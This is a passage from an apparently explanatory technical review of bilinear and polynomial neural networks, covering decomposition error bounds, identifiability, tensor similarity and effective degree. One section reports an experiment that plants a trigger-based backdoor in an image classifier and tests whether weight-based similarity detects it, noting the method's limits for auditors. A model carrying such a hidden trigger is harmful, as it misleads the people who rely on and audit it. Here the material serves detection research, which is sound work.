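This version follows Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, who state the condition in terms of the squared error of the tensor. Dooms and colleagues print it slightly differently, with the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix in place of the sum of its eigenvalues. That is a mistake, or at least a slip of notation, because the eigenvalues are already squares and the printed version squares them again. Many small directions then seem to weigh almost nothing. Take the one-layer network

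x₀² + 0.1(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀²).

Deleting the last hundred inputs satisfies the printed condition for ε = 18%, but it changes the tensor by 71% of its norm. Using the sum of the eigenvalues fixes the problem without changing the algorithm.

With this correction, any network with bonds of the same reduced sizes must lose at least as much at each bond as ODT deletes there. ODT's error is therefore at most √15, or about 3.9, times the smallest possible error for three layers, and at most about 45 times for ten. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a collection of open questions from a workshop, notes that the best known general bounds for tree-shaped decompositions all come from sequences of SVDs like ODT's. Its contributors know of no efficient algorithm that improves on these bounds in general.

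A small change in the tensor can still be a large change in the output. Each output is the dot product of the tensor with 2^L copies of the input multiplied together. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the output error is at most

ε‖T‖ · ‖x‖^(2^L),

where ‖T‖ is the tensor's Frobenius norm and ‖x‖ is the length of the input, including the constant. For an input of length 2, the last factor is 256 with three layers and about 4 × 10⁹ with five.

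Errors can really grow like this. Suppose a three-layer network computes

x₁⁸ + 0.01x₂⁸.

Deleting x₂ changes the tensor by 1% of its norm. At the input (1, 1), the output falls from 1.01 to 1, which is also about 1%. At (1, 2), it falls from 3.56 to 1, so the deleted direction supplied most of the output there despite its small weight in the tensor. With five layers, the exponent would be 32, and the deleted term at (1, 2) would be about 43 million times as large as the remaining one.

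ODT can also overestimate a direction's importance. Suppose the first layer computes x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and the second combines them into x₁²x₂² − (x₁x₂)², which is always zero. ODT still gives all three directions the same positive weight, because it averages only over the two input slots within each layer. The terms cancel only when the average covers all four input slots of the whole stack. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain, this full averaging would destroy the tree structure that keeps the calculation small.

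A direction's weight in the tensor is therefore only a rough guide to its effect on the function. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work. ODT uses no data to choose the dimensions, but the finding that 70% of them are unnecessary rests on test images, so it is empirical, like most results in interpretability.

### Few directions, but dense connections

Dooms and colleagues call their results preliminary and limit them to small models. They expect deeper networks to contain complicated interactions across several layers, which would be harder to interpret in full. The CompInterp tutorial points out that deeper networks are also hard to train, because repeated squaring can make training unstable after only a few layers.

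The house-number network used normalisation that divides by one average for all inputs. After training, the team merged this average into a neighbouring matrix, so the finished network is an exact polynomial. The tutorial warns that this is not enough when input lengths vary too much. It recommends dividing each vector by its own length instead, but that operation is not a polynomial, and ODT's analysis of the whole stack does not cover it.

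ODT leaves fewer directions at each bond, but Logan Riggs, who worked with Dooms on tensor similarity, is concerned that the remaining directions can still be densely connected from one layer to the next. A feature in a later layer may then depend on nearly all combinations of the earlier ones, which makes it hard to explain in terms of them. In the house-number network, the first two layers became sparse after the decomposition, even though ODT does not try to produce sparse layers. But the third layer, which does most of the multiplication, stayed dense, with about 13 effective inputs. Thirteen inputs can form 91 different products, counting squares, for each of the ten digits.

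Riggs also objects that ODT, which is essentially an SVD, forces the directions to be perpendicular. Suppose an output is the sum of the squared responses to two overlapping patterns of equal length, such as two strokes that share some pixels. The eigenvectors are then the sum and the difference of the patterns, and neither matches a pattern that the network uses. A bond with 256 dimensions can also have at most 256 perpendicular directions, whereas networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. Riggs suggests rotating the directions to reduce their number and the number of connections, but he thinks keeping them perpendicular would hinder this.

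A small description of a network can still be hard to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, accounts for this by dividing the length of an explanation into two parts. The first part describes the network's components and how they connect, and the second relates those components to concepts that people understand. Compressing a network improves the explanation only if it shortens the first part by more than it lengthens the second. The paper proves that compression always helps if the measure of compression gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret. But this assumes that someone has found such a measure, and the proof does not show that the Frobenius norm is one. The pictures of digits are evidence that ODT's directions can be understandable, at least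 for a small image classifier whose early layers are almost linear.

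## Does the polynomial identify the network, and can two networks be compared through it?

The polynomial of a deep bilinear network does not always determine what its layers compute. For example, two bilinear layers can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ by forming x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in the first layer and multiplying them in the second. They can also form x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ first. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same polynomial, but they have no hidden feature in common. A decomposition such as ODT would return different features for each.

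This also makes it harder to compare networks. Researchers often want to know whether two networks compute the same function, for example after simplifying a network or training it further. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced tensor similarity, a score that compares two networks using only their weights. For single bilinear layers, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. For deeper networks, the efficiently computable version can return 0 for two networks that compute the same function, as it does for the two stacks above.

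### Changing the basis between layers

Even the first stack has many equivalent forms. Call its features a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄. The first layer could output their sum s and difference d instead, because

ab = (s² − d²)/4,

and the second layer can compute the right-hand side just as easily. This is a case of the gauge symmetry described earlier, in which an invertible matrix and its inverse cancel at a bond. With 256 dimensions between the layers, that matrix has 65,536 entries to choose.

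Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, note that tree-shaped decompositions are never unique. A CP decomposition, which is a flat sum of products, is usually unique except for the order of its terms and the scale of their factors. A tree-shaped decomposition makes a deep network small enough to store, but it does not fully determine the features inside the network.

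A change of basis can't turn the first stack into the second, because x₁x₃ is not a linear combination of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. Whatever the basis, the set of quadratics available to the second layer differs between the stacks. The number of such alternatives grows quickly with depth. A two-layer stack can group four inputs in three ways, and a three-layer stack can group eight inputs in 315 ways. Different groupings of the same inputs give networks with different features but the same polynomial.

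Residual connections remove the freedom to change the basis because, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, the residual stream carries the input through all the layers in its original coordinates. But the choice of grouping remains. Suppose the stream has three spare entries that start at zero. The first layer writes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ into two of them, the second layer writes their product into the third, and the readout uses only the third. The output is the same if the first layer writes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ instead.

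### Uniqueness for almost all weights

The weights in these examples are special, and networks with ordinary weights may have no such alternatives. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for networks that alternate linear maps with raising every entry to a fixed power. When the power is two, each step is a bilinear layer with L = R, which squares each hidden unit instead of multiplying two different ones.

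Reordering the hidden units of such a network never changes its function, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α². *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) notes that rescaling alone gives infinitely many weight settings for the same function. An architecture is globally identifiable if, for almost all weights, every setting that gives the same function differs only by reordering and rescaling. It is finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many settings give the same function, when settings that differ only by reordering and rescaling are counted as one.

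The main theorem shows that a deep network is finitely identifiable if each squaring step, together with the linear maps on either side of it, is finitely identifiable on its own. For this check, a step may have no more inputs than the width of the narrowest layer before it. A single step is a flat sum of powers, so the known conditions for a unique CP decomposition apply to it. A squaring network is finitely identifiable if no layer is wider than the one before and every layer, including the output, has at least two entries.

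One output is not enough because a single quadratic can be a sum of squares in infinitely many ways. For example,

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

and any other rotation of the two axes works too. With two outputs, the same squares have to produce both quadratics, which usually leaves only one choice. Layers can also be too wide. If a layer has more squares than there are independent quadratics in its inputs (32,896 for 256 inputs), some of them are redundant and identifiability fails.

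Finite identifiability still allows several different networks to compute the same polynomial. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the squares, and squares again. Another starts with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring these gives (x₁² + x₂²)² and 4x₁²x₂², and subtracting the second from the first gives the other output. The whole network is therefore not unique, even though each squaring step is unique on its own. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost all weights give a unique network, but they have not proved this for deep networks.

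### Counting dimensions, and the bottleneck theorem

Identifiability is closely related to the size of the set of polynomials an architecture can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposed measuring this set by its dimension. A network with two inputs, two squaring units and three outputs has ten weights, but scaling a unit's input weights can be undone by scaling its output weights, so at most eight dimensions remain. Three quadratics in two variables have nine coefficients. The network can't produce every combination of these coefficients, because its three outputs are mixtures of only two squares and so are linearly dependent.

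If the dimension of the set equals the number of weights minus the number of rescalings, almost every polynomial in it comes from only finitely many networks, up to rescaling. If the dimension is smaller, there are infinitely many. To compute the dimension, one can choose random weights and find the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how each coefficient changes with each weight. This also works for bilinear stacks in which L and R differ, if one subtracts their own symmetries. The method is feasible only for small networks, because the matrix has a row for every coefficient.

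Kileel and colleagues also proved that, with d₀ ≥ 2 inputs, a bottleneck layer of width 2d₀ − 2 keeps a sufficiently deep network from reaching some polynomials of its degree, however wide the other layers are. For 256 inputs this width is 510, so a deep squaring network that is 256 wide throughout is well below it. The theorem limits which polynomials a network of a given shape can represent, but it does not show how many networks represent each one. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) studies the smallest widths that avoid such limits.

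### Do the theorems cover bilinear networks?

The theorem of Usevich and colleagues covers quadratic layers only when L = R. One can rewrite any product as a difference of squares, but not in a unique way:

uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)² = ¼(su + v/s)² − ¼(su − v/s)²

for every nonzero number s. A bilinear layer rewritten in this form has infinitely many settings that do not arise from reordering or rescaling the individual squares. Its weights belong to the exceptional cases that the theorem leaves out. So the theorem does not apply to χ-nets, whose L and R are separate matrices.

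Constant inputs are less of a problem. Usevich and colleagues proved that squaring networks with biases are still finitely identifiable if their widths do not increase and they have at least two outputs. This case needed a separate proof. A squaring unit with a bias computes (w · x + b)², where b can be treated as the weight on a constant input. The enlarged weight matrices then contain a fixed row that passes the constant along, so results about almost all matrices do not automatically apply to them.

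*Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) extends the theory to residual connections. Each layer in these networks adds its squared units directly to the stream, without a matrix D to mix them. Without biases, the polynomial determines the weights for almost all choices of weights, except that all the weights into a unit can change sign together, since z and −z have the same square. The units can't be reordered, because each adds its output to one fixed entry of the stream.

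Their theorems need a power of at least three when the network has biases. Adding a constant k to a value p before squaring changes the result by 2kp + k². This change has the same degree as the part of the stream from the layers below, so a change in those layers might cancel it. With cubing, the change includes 3kp², whose degree is too high for the layers below to cancel.

None of these theorems covers networks that combine residual connections, constant inputs, and separate L and R matrices, so we don't know whether examples like the two groupings of x₁x₂x₃x₄ are rare among such networks.

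### Comparing two functions through their tensors

Although the function does not determine the layers, it does determine the fully symmetrised tensor of the whole network. For a quadratic function f without lower-degree terms, one can recover the symmetric table B from the function's values:

B(u, v) = ½[f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v)].

This is called polarisation, and a similar formula exists for every degree. With a constant input, the same rule also covers lower-degree terms. Two networks of the same degree therefore compute the same function exactly when their fully symmetrised tensors are equal. The tensor for x₁x₂x₃x₄ has four input slots, which the four inputs can fill in 24 orders. Full symmetrisation gives each order a weight of 1/24, however the network groups the inputs.

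Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of two such tensors. One multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the Frobenius norms of both tensors. The result lies between −1 and 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it reaches 1 only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. This is the central guarantee of the method: with full symmetrisation, a score of 1 means that the two functions are equal up to a positive factor, and any other score means that they are not. (The factor can still matter, since doubling all the scores of a classifier makes it more confident.)

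Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a version based on average behaviour. Instead of matching entries, it takes the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs whose entries are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They call this the Gaussian metric. A result known as Isserlis' theorem gives the average without sampling, as a sum over all ways of pairing up the input slots. For two quadratics with symmetric matrices P and Q, the average product is

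2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is twice the sum of products of matching entries, and the second comes from pairing slots within the same tensor. For example, x₁² and x₂² have no matching entries, so the plain score is 0. The Gaussian score is ⅓, because both outputs are never negative and so agree to some extent.

The paper describes the Gaussian metric as the stricter of the two, but both have the same central guarantee, so they return 1 for exactly the same pairs of functions. They differ only in the scores they give to functions that are not equal.

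### Why the calculation fails for deep networks

For deep networks, neither version is feasible to compute exactly in general. Comparing the product network from the section on finite degree with x₁x₂…xₙ would give the permanent of the network's weight matrix, up to a known factor, and computing the permanent is #P-hard. The appendix of the tensor similarity paper symmetrises each layer separately to keep the tree structure intact.

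This makes the calculation cheap. It works from the inputs to the outputs and keeps a Gram matrix G, whose entries measure the overlap between each feature of network A and each feature of network B at the same depth. At the start, G is the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same inputs. Each layer then replaces G with

G′ = D_A (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_Bᵀ,

where LL is L_A G L_Bᵀ and the other three matrices combine the L and R matrices in the same way. The sum of the diagonal entries after the last layer is the overlap of the two whole tensors. ODT's Gram matrices use the same kind of shortcut, but they describe one network and run from the output down. Each layer needs only a few matrix multiplications, so the cost grows linearly with depth.

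Now apply this to the two stacks. In the first layer, two products overlap only if both of their factors match, in either order. The products x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ share x₁, but x₂ and x₃ do not match, so their overlap is 0. Every other pair also shares exactly one factor:

| | x₁x₃ | x₂x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 (only x₁ in common) | 0 (only x₂ in common) |
| x₃x₄ | 0 (only x₃ in common) | 0 (only x₄ in common) |

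The Gram matrix is zero after one layer, and it stays zero because the next layer only multiplies and adds the matrix's entries. The score is therefore 0, as if the two networks had nothing in common, even though they compute the same function.

Symmetrising each layer separately spreads the first stack's weight over only 8 of the 24 orders of the four variables, those that keep x₁ next to x₂ and x₃ next to x₄. The second stack uses a different 8, and the remaining 8 belong to the third way of pairing the variables. The two stacks' tensors therefore share no nonzero entry until each is averaged over all 24 orders.

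According to the appendix, symmetrising each layer removes all the freedom that comes from permuting inputs, so one can compare any networks with the same tree structure. The two stacks have the same tree structure, so they are a counterexample.

A score of exactly 1 proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, because each layerwise tensor determines its function. A low score does not prove that they differ, but the Schwartz–Zippel test on random inputs can check whether they do, and the two stacks pass it every time.

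A score close to 1 can also mislead. Consider the two-layer networks

10(x₁²)(x₂²) − 10(x₁x₂)² + (x₃²)² and 10(x₁²)(x₂²) − 10(x₁x₂)² − (x₃²)²,

where the brackets show what the first layer computes. The first two terms cancel in both networks, which leaves x₃⁴ and −x₃⁴. These functions are exact opposites, so their true similarity is −1. But the layerwise calculation still counts the terms that cancel. Adding up the squared entries gives 75 for the shared part and 1 for the last term, so the score is (75 − 1)/(75 + 1), or about 0.97. Training that penalises large weights should discourage such waste, but the score alone can't show whether a network contains it.

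### Tests on single layers

None of these problems affects a network with a single bilinear layer, because symmetrising that layer symmetrises the whole tensor. Most of the paper's experiments use single-layer networks.

One experiment tested whether the score could detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off. The team trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They then continued training with 10% of the images labelled as 9 and stamped with a small black diamond in the top right corner. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

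The team compared checkpoints from before and after the change. Their split score is the average similarity within each of the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means clearer separation.

| Measure | Split score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
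| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints better than comparing outputs on clean images, and somewhat better than comparing the weights directly. Testing with the trigger worked best, but an auditor would not normally know the trigger. The auditor would not need to know that 9 was the target, since they could compute the scores for all ten digits and look for the largest change. However, the method needs a checkpoint from before the backdoor was added, and it shows only that something changed, without revealing the diamond.

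A second experiment tested whether the score could track one digit as the network learned and forgot it. The team trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added the others one at a time. They continued on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9 and finally put it back. The part of the tensor for the digit 9 fell into two clear groups, depending on whether 9 was in the training set. Continuing to train on the same data did not create a new group, so extra training alone did not explain the split. The cosine similarity of the weights and a standard comparison of the outputs showed the same changes much more weakly.

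The team also trained another network of the same shape from a different random start and recorded how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9. The similarity between the first network and this change rose when the first network learned the 9 and fell when the network forgot the digit. This test is harder because hidden units in separately trained networks have no common order, so they can't be compared directly.

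In the third experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and only much later find a rule that works on new ones, which researchers call grokking. Tensor similarity divided the training run into three phases: the random start, memorisation and the solution the network ended with. The network kept changing after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%. The frequencies it used to represent the numbers settled only near the end of training, and the similarity scores tracked these changes without anyone having to work out the algorithm first.

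### A two-layer language model

The only deeper network in the experiments is a small language model with two bilinear attention layers, no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters. The team trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's predictions of common short phrases also kept changing through most of training, which suggests that the later phases reflect real changes.

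The paper does not state which metric it used for this network. The main text presents the Gaussian metric as the general method, but the recursion in the appendix uses layerwise symmetrisation. A score computed with the exact Gaussian metric should closely match a comparison of the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. The team also made that comparison, and it did not show the later phases that the tensor score showed. This suggests that the tensor score did not use the exact Gaussian metric, although differences in input scale or normalisation could also have contributed to the mismatch.

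If the team used the layerwise version, some transitions could come from regrouping products between the two layers without changing the function. The paper also does not identify what the model learned at each transition. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical for a small attention model, but it provides weaker evidence about the function than the single-layer results do.

### Do random inputs give the right measure?

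The Gaussian metric averages over inputs that look nothing like text. A reader objected that for a language model, most of the measured difference would come from behaviour on random strings, which nobody cares about. The researchers replied that they consider this an advantage. A backdoor, for instance, is designed not to trigger on ordinary inputs, so a score based on ordinary text would miss it.

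The reply is convincing for backdoors but less so for other uses. Random strings dominate the score, so it is of little help in judging whether two models write equally good summaries. The score could be large even if the models agree closely on real text, and a small but important difference on real text could barely affect it.

In an appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts output similarity on non-Gaussian inputs. They trained single-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of these, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.61. Many of the weights there had little effect on the outputs, but they still affected tensor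 similarity.

Text is probably more like the ninth case than the other eight, because possible strings vastly outnumber the ones people write. The researchers suggest replacing the standard Gaussian with a metric based on the covariance of a chosen dataset, which records how pairs of inputs vary together. In the layerwise calculation, this only requires starting from the covariance matrix instead of the identity. But the score would then depend on data, and the method was meant to avoid using data. A covariance matrix also leaves out patterns among three or more inputs, so random inputs that match it would still differ greatly from real sentences.

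## Do trained networks use their high-degree terms?

Some trained networks use their high-degree terms even when the task does not require them. In *Interaction Decompositions for Tensor Network Regression*, Convy and Whaley (2022) split the outputs of trained image classifiers by degree. Accuracy kept rising as they added higher-degree terms, up to terms that multiply more than 30 pixels. But classifiers of the same design, limited to terms that multiply at most eight pixels, did about as well. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a deep bilinear network with residual connections, although it requires little more than a modified forward pass.

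The nominal degree, 2^L for L bilinear layers, depends only on the architecture. The effective degree is the highest degree whose terms contribute noticeably to a trained network's output. It depends on the weights, the inputs, and what counts as a noticeable contribution.

### When is a term small enough to ignore?

Take the function x + 0.001x⁸, which a three-layer stack with a constant input can compute. There are several reasonable ways to compare its two terms, and they disagree:

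| Comparison | x | 0.001x⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.001 |
| Value at x = ½ | 0.5 | 0.000004 |
| Value at x = 3 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mean square over standard Gaussian inputs | 1 | 2.0 |

For pixel values between −½ and ½, the second term is small enough to drop safely. At x = 3, it is more than twice as large as the first. Over Gaussian inputs, its mean square is also twice that of the first term, because a few large inputs dominate the average of x¹⁶.

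Dooms and colleagues found that the first two χ-net layers are nearly linear as measured by the Frobenius norm. That norm compares only coefficients, as in the first row, so the layers may not be nearly linear on real images. Dooms and colleagues left using data statistics in the decomposition to later work.

A term's effect on accuracy can also differ from its effect on the scores. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a term that adds 100 to every score changes no answers, while one that adds 0.01 to a single score can change the answer when two classes are nearly tied. A term can also be zero on ordinary inputs and matter only on rare ones, as in a network with a backdoor.

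### Splitting a forward pass by degree

To measure the contributions at a given input x, one can store the residual stream as separate vectors f₁, f₂, …, f_K, one for each degree. At the start, f₁ is x and the other vectors are zero. Each residual layer B then updates the list:

f_k ← f_k + Σ_{i+j=k} B(f_i, f_j).

The sum covers all ordered pairs of degrees that add up to k, and the value of every vector on the right-hand side is its value before the layer is applied.

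Suppose there is one input, x = 1, and two layers that each add 0.1 times the square of the stream.

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.221 |

In the second layer, f₂ increases by 0.1 × 1 × 1, the cubic part f₃ by 0.1 × (1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1), and f₄ by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. The parts now sum to 1.221, which matches the ordinary forward pass, 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.1².

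Multiplication never lowers the degree, so one can compute the parts of the output up to any degree K exactly while ignoring all higher-degree terms. Subtracting the sum of these parts from the ordinary output gives the total of the higher-degree terms. For a twelve-layer network, which has a nominal degree of 4,096, eight parts and one ordinary run give the total contribution of degrees 9 to 4,096 on a given input. Separating the parts by evaluating the network at different multiples of x would take more than 4,000 runs and very high numerical precision.

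With K parts, each layer applies its matrices about K times and forms K(K − 1)/2 entry-by-entry products. For K = 8 that makes 28 products, where an ordinary pass forms one, and the number per layer doesn't depend on the network's depth. A constant input adds a part f₀, which raises the number to 45. Convy and Whaley track degree the same way in other tensor networks, by giving every intermediate tensor an extra index for it.

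The calculation takes little compute because the input is fixed. Products such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are then numbers, and the network adds them before the next multiplication. In the house-number network, the degree-8 part for one photograph is ten numbers, one for each digit. A description that holds for every input has to keep the products separate, which takes hundreds of trillions of coefficients.

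Even a quadratic can have too many coefficients to fit with the general formula. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has 307,720 products of two pixels, counting squares. Belrose and Rigg found that fitting a coefficient for each would require a matrix of about 95 billion entries, more than a high-end graphics card can hold. For layers with tens of thousands of dimensions, they consider degree two the highest degree that is feasible to compute in closed form.

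The split also depends on which input counts as zero. The function x⁸ has only a degree-8 part. But if all the inputs lie close to 1, one can write x = 1 + z and get

x⁸ = 1 + 8z + 28z² + …,

which is almost linear for small z. Two people who centre the same data differently can therefore report different degrees for the same network.

### Networks that use degrees they do not need

Convy and Whaley shrank the images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to 8 × 8 pixels and scaled each pixel to a number between −½ and ½. Their models compute a weighted sum of 2⁶⁴ products, one for each subset of the 64 pixels, with degrees from 0 to 64. A tensor network in the shape of a ring or a tree stores the weights. The tree resembles an unfolded bilinear stack, but each leaf receives a different pixel, nodes in the same row have separate weights, and there are no residual connections.

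They trained ten models of each shape on each dataset in the usual way, then split the outputs into parts by degree. On MNIST, the parts were largest around degrees 10 to 15. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest parts had degrees of about 17 to 23 and average sizes between 100 and 10,000. The final scores have to lie roughly between 0 and 1, so these parts must mostly cancel.

Adding the parts in order of degree raised accuracy on MNIST until degree 31 for the rings and 38 for the trees, and on Fashion-MNIST until degrees 44 and 54, respectively. Parts with an average size of about 0.001 still helped. But most parts classified images no better than chance when used alone, so the high-degree parts mainly correct the sum of the lower ones. Convy and Whaley conclude that up to 75% of the degrees contribute meaningfully.

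They then trained new models of the same design whose outputs contained only terms up to a chosen degree. The table compares these models with versions of the original tree networks that had all terms above the same degree removed.

| Highest degree | MNIST, original cut off | MNIST, trained with the limit | Fashion-MNIST, original cut off | Fashion-MNIST, trained with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
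| 1 | 22% | 84.8% | 18% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 42% | 96.4% | 21% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 61% | 98.4% | 21% | 82.8% |
| 8 | 72% | 98.6% | 22% | 83.4% |
| 64 (no limit) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 83.4% | 83.4% |

The original networks depend on their high-degree terms, but the tasks do not require them. With a limit of eight, a model uses fewer than one in a billion of the available products but performs almost as well, and slightly better on MNIST. The usual training objective scores only the total output, so it does not train the low-degree terms to be useful by themselves.

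Convy and Whaley suggest two possible reasons for the slight gain. The unrestricted models may overfit more, or avoiding harmful high-degree coefficients may make the low-degree ones worse, because the same small tensors determine the coefficients of every degree. The second reason could also apply to bilinear stacks, since each layer's tensor appears in terms of many degrees. The experiment doesn't show how many products matter within a degree, because the split gives only their total.

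One could run the same test on a residual bilinear network by keeping only f₁ to f_K during training. The network would then have degree at most K, however many layers it had, and would take roughly K times the usual compute. This would show directly whether the task needs higher degrees.

### A good low-degree fit does not imply a low degree

Belrose and Rigg found a close quadratic fit for a ReLU network with only one hidden layer. That network had no composition of layers to raise the degree, so the result provides no evidence about whether deep trained networks have a low effective degree.

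A fitted quadratic is also different from the quadratic part of a polynomial. For example, x³ has no linear part, but over standard Gaussian inputs its best linear fit is 3x, which explains 60% of the variance. A fit can reproduce much of what the higher-degree terms do on typical inputs, so a quadratic might fit a deep bilinear network well even if the degree-by-degree pass showed large parts of degree eight. Similarly, the original networks of Convy and Whaley performed badly when cut off at degree eight, but a good degree-8 fit to the same function may still exist.

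The fits do capture something that the ReLU network relies on. Belrose and Rigg removed the ten pixel patterns that determine the output of their linear fit from the test images. People could still recognise the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to about chance. Removing just four of the patterns brought it below 50%.

Belrose and Rigg also repeated the fits at many points during training. From about step 500 to step 4,000, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit hardly changed. They interpret this as a period in which the network learns mostly quadratic features, which is consistent with earlier findings that networks learn simple patterns first. But they did not fit any polynomial above degree two, so they could not tell whether a cubic period follows.

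People who want a useful low-degree part usually have to train for it. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes polynomial classifiers that monitor a language model's internal activity for safety. Training the full polynomial does not guarantee that its first few degrees work well as a classifier on their own, so the method trains one degree at a time and freezes the lower degrees before adding the next. It can do this because each degree has its own weights, whereas in a residual bilinear network, changing the first layer changes the terms of every degree from two up.

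### Measuring degree along lines between images

Larger networks provide some related evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blend one data point gradually into another, run the network at several points along the way, and fit a polynomial to its outputs. They write the fit as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials T_k with coefficients c_k, and compute

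Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|,

averaged over many pairs of data points. They call this number the effective degree, although it is an average degree and not a cut-off. For T₁ + 0.1T₈ it is about 1.6. If the coefficient 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the number approaches 1, whereas the ordinary degree stays at 8 until the coefficient is exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data, a polynomial keeps its full degree along almost every line between randomly drawn points, so high degrees can be detected by looking only along lines. For a three-layer bilinear network, nine evaluations per line would give the exact coefficients.

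They tested the measure on standard image networks, which are not polynomials. Among networks trained with 27 different settings on CIFAR-10, those with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In a grokking task, division modulo 97, the effective degree rose while the network memorised the training examples, peaked near the point where the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell.

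Zhang and colleagues also used a version of the measure as a penalty during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer from 87.8% to between 90.0% and 90.8%, depending on the version. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a larger vision transformer from 71.4% to 72.8%. These gains, like the MNIST results, suggest that ordinary training can produce more high-degree variation than the task needs. But the penalty uses the sum Σ k|c_k| without the measure's division, so it also discourages linear changes in the output, which could account for some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty can fail when simple features are easy to exploit but generalise poorly.

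### Small images, and the missing measurement for language

On the 8 × 8 MNIST images, linear terms alone reach about 85% accuracy and adding products of two pixels raises it to 96%, which leaves little for higher degrees to improve. If a deep network trained on such images were nearly quadratic, the dataset would be enough to explain it, and the result would not be evidence that training favours low degrees in general. The same applies to the χ-net, whose accuracy on house numbers rises by only 1.6 percentage points from one layer to three.

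Language may require more factors, since the right next word can depend on several earlier words together. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measures a degree inside Pythia, a family of open language models, but it is the degree of a readout. The experiment trains probes, which are small classifiers on the model's internal activity, to detect simple true-or-false properties. It then combines their scores with polynomials to predict logical combinations of the properties. For example, the XOR of two values a and b that are each 0 or 1 equals

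a + b − 2ab,

so a linear combination cannot represent it, however much data one has. The lowest degree that worked was stable across layers and model sizes, as long as the simple properties were available. This shows how many scores a reader has to multiply to recover the combination. It does not reveal how many input factors the language model multiplied to produce the properties in the first place.

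No published work seems to report the size of each degree's contribution in a deep residual bilinear network, for language or any other task. The two-layer attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues would be a good candidate for this measurement. Each of its layers has degree five, so its nominal degree is 25 before the final normalisation. The bookkeeping above extends to products of five factors. They compared whole checkpoints of this model but did not split its output by degree.

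The closest precedent is Redwood's unpublished work on small language models, where second- and third-order terms partly corrected the lower-order ones. Convy and Whaley found the same kind of correction in image classifiers, so it is risky to assume that the first few degrees of a trained language model approximate the whole model. Measuring the size of the terms at each degree is not enough to test this assumption, because large terms can cancel. One would also have to remove all terms above each degree in turn and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

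## Does the analysis carry over to transformer language models?

The analysis carries over only in part. One can build a transformer almost entirely from multiplications, and in experiments so far such models learn nearly as well as ordinary ones. But each block multiplies the polynomial's degree by ten, and the normalisation that keeps large models stable is not a polynomial operation. The bilinear language models with the best evidence of good performance use this normalisation, so they are not exact polynomials, and nobody has yet worked out how even a small one produces its predictions.

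### Attention without softmax

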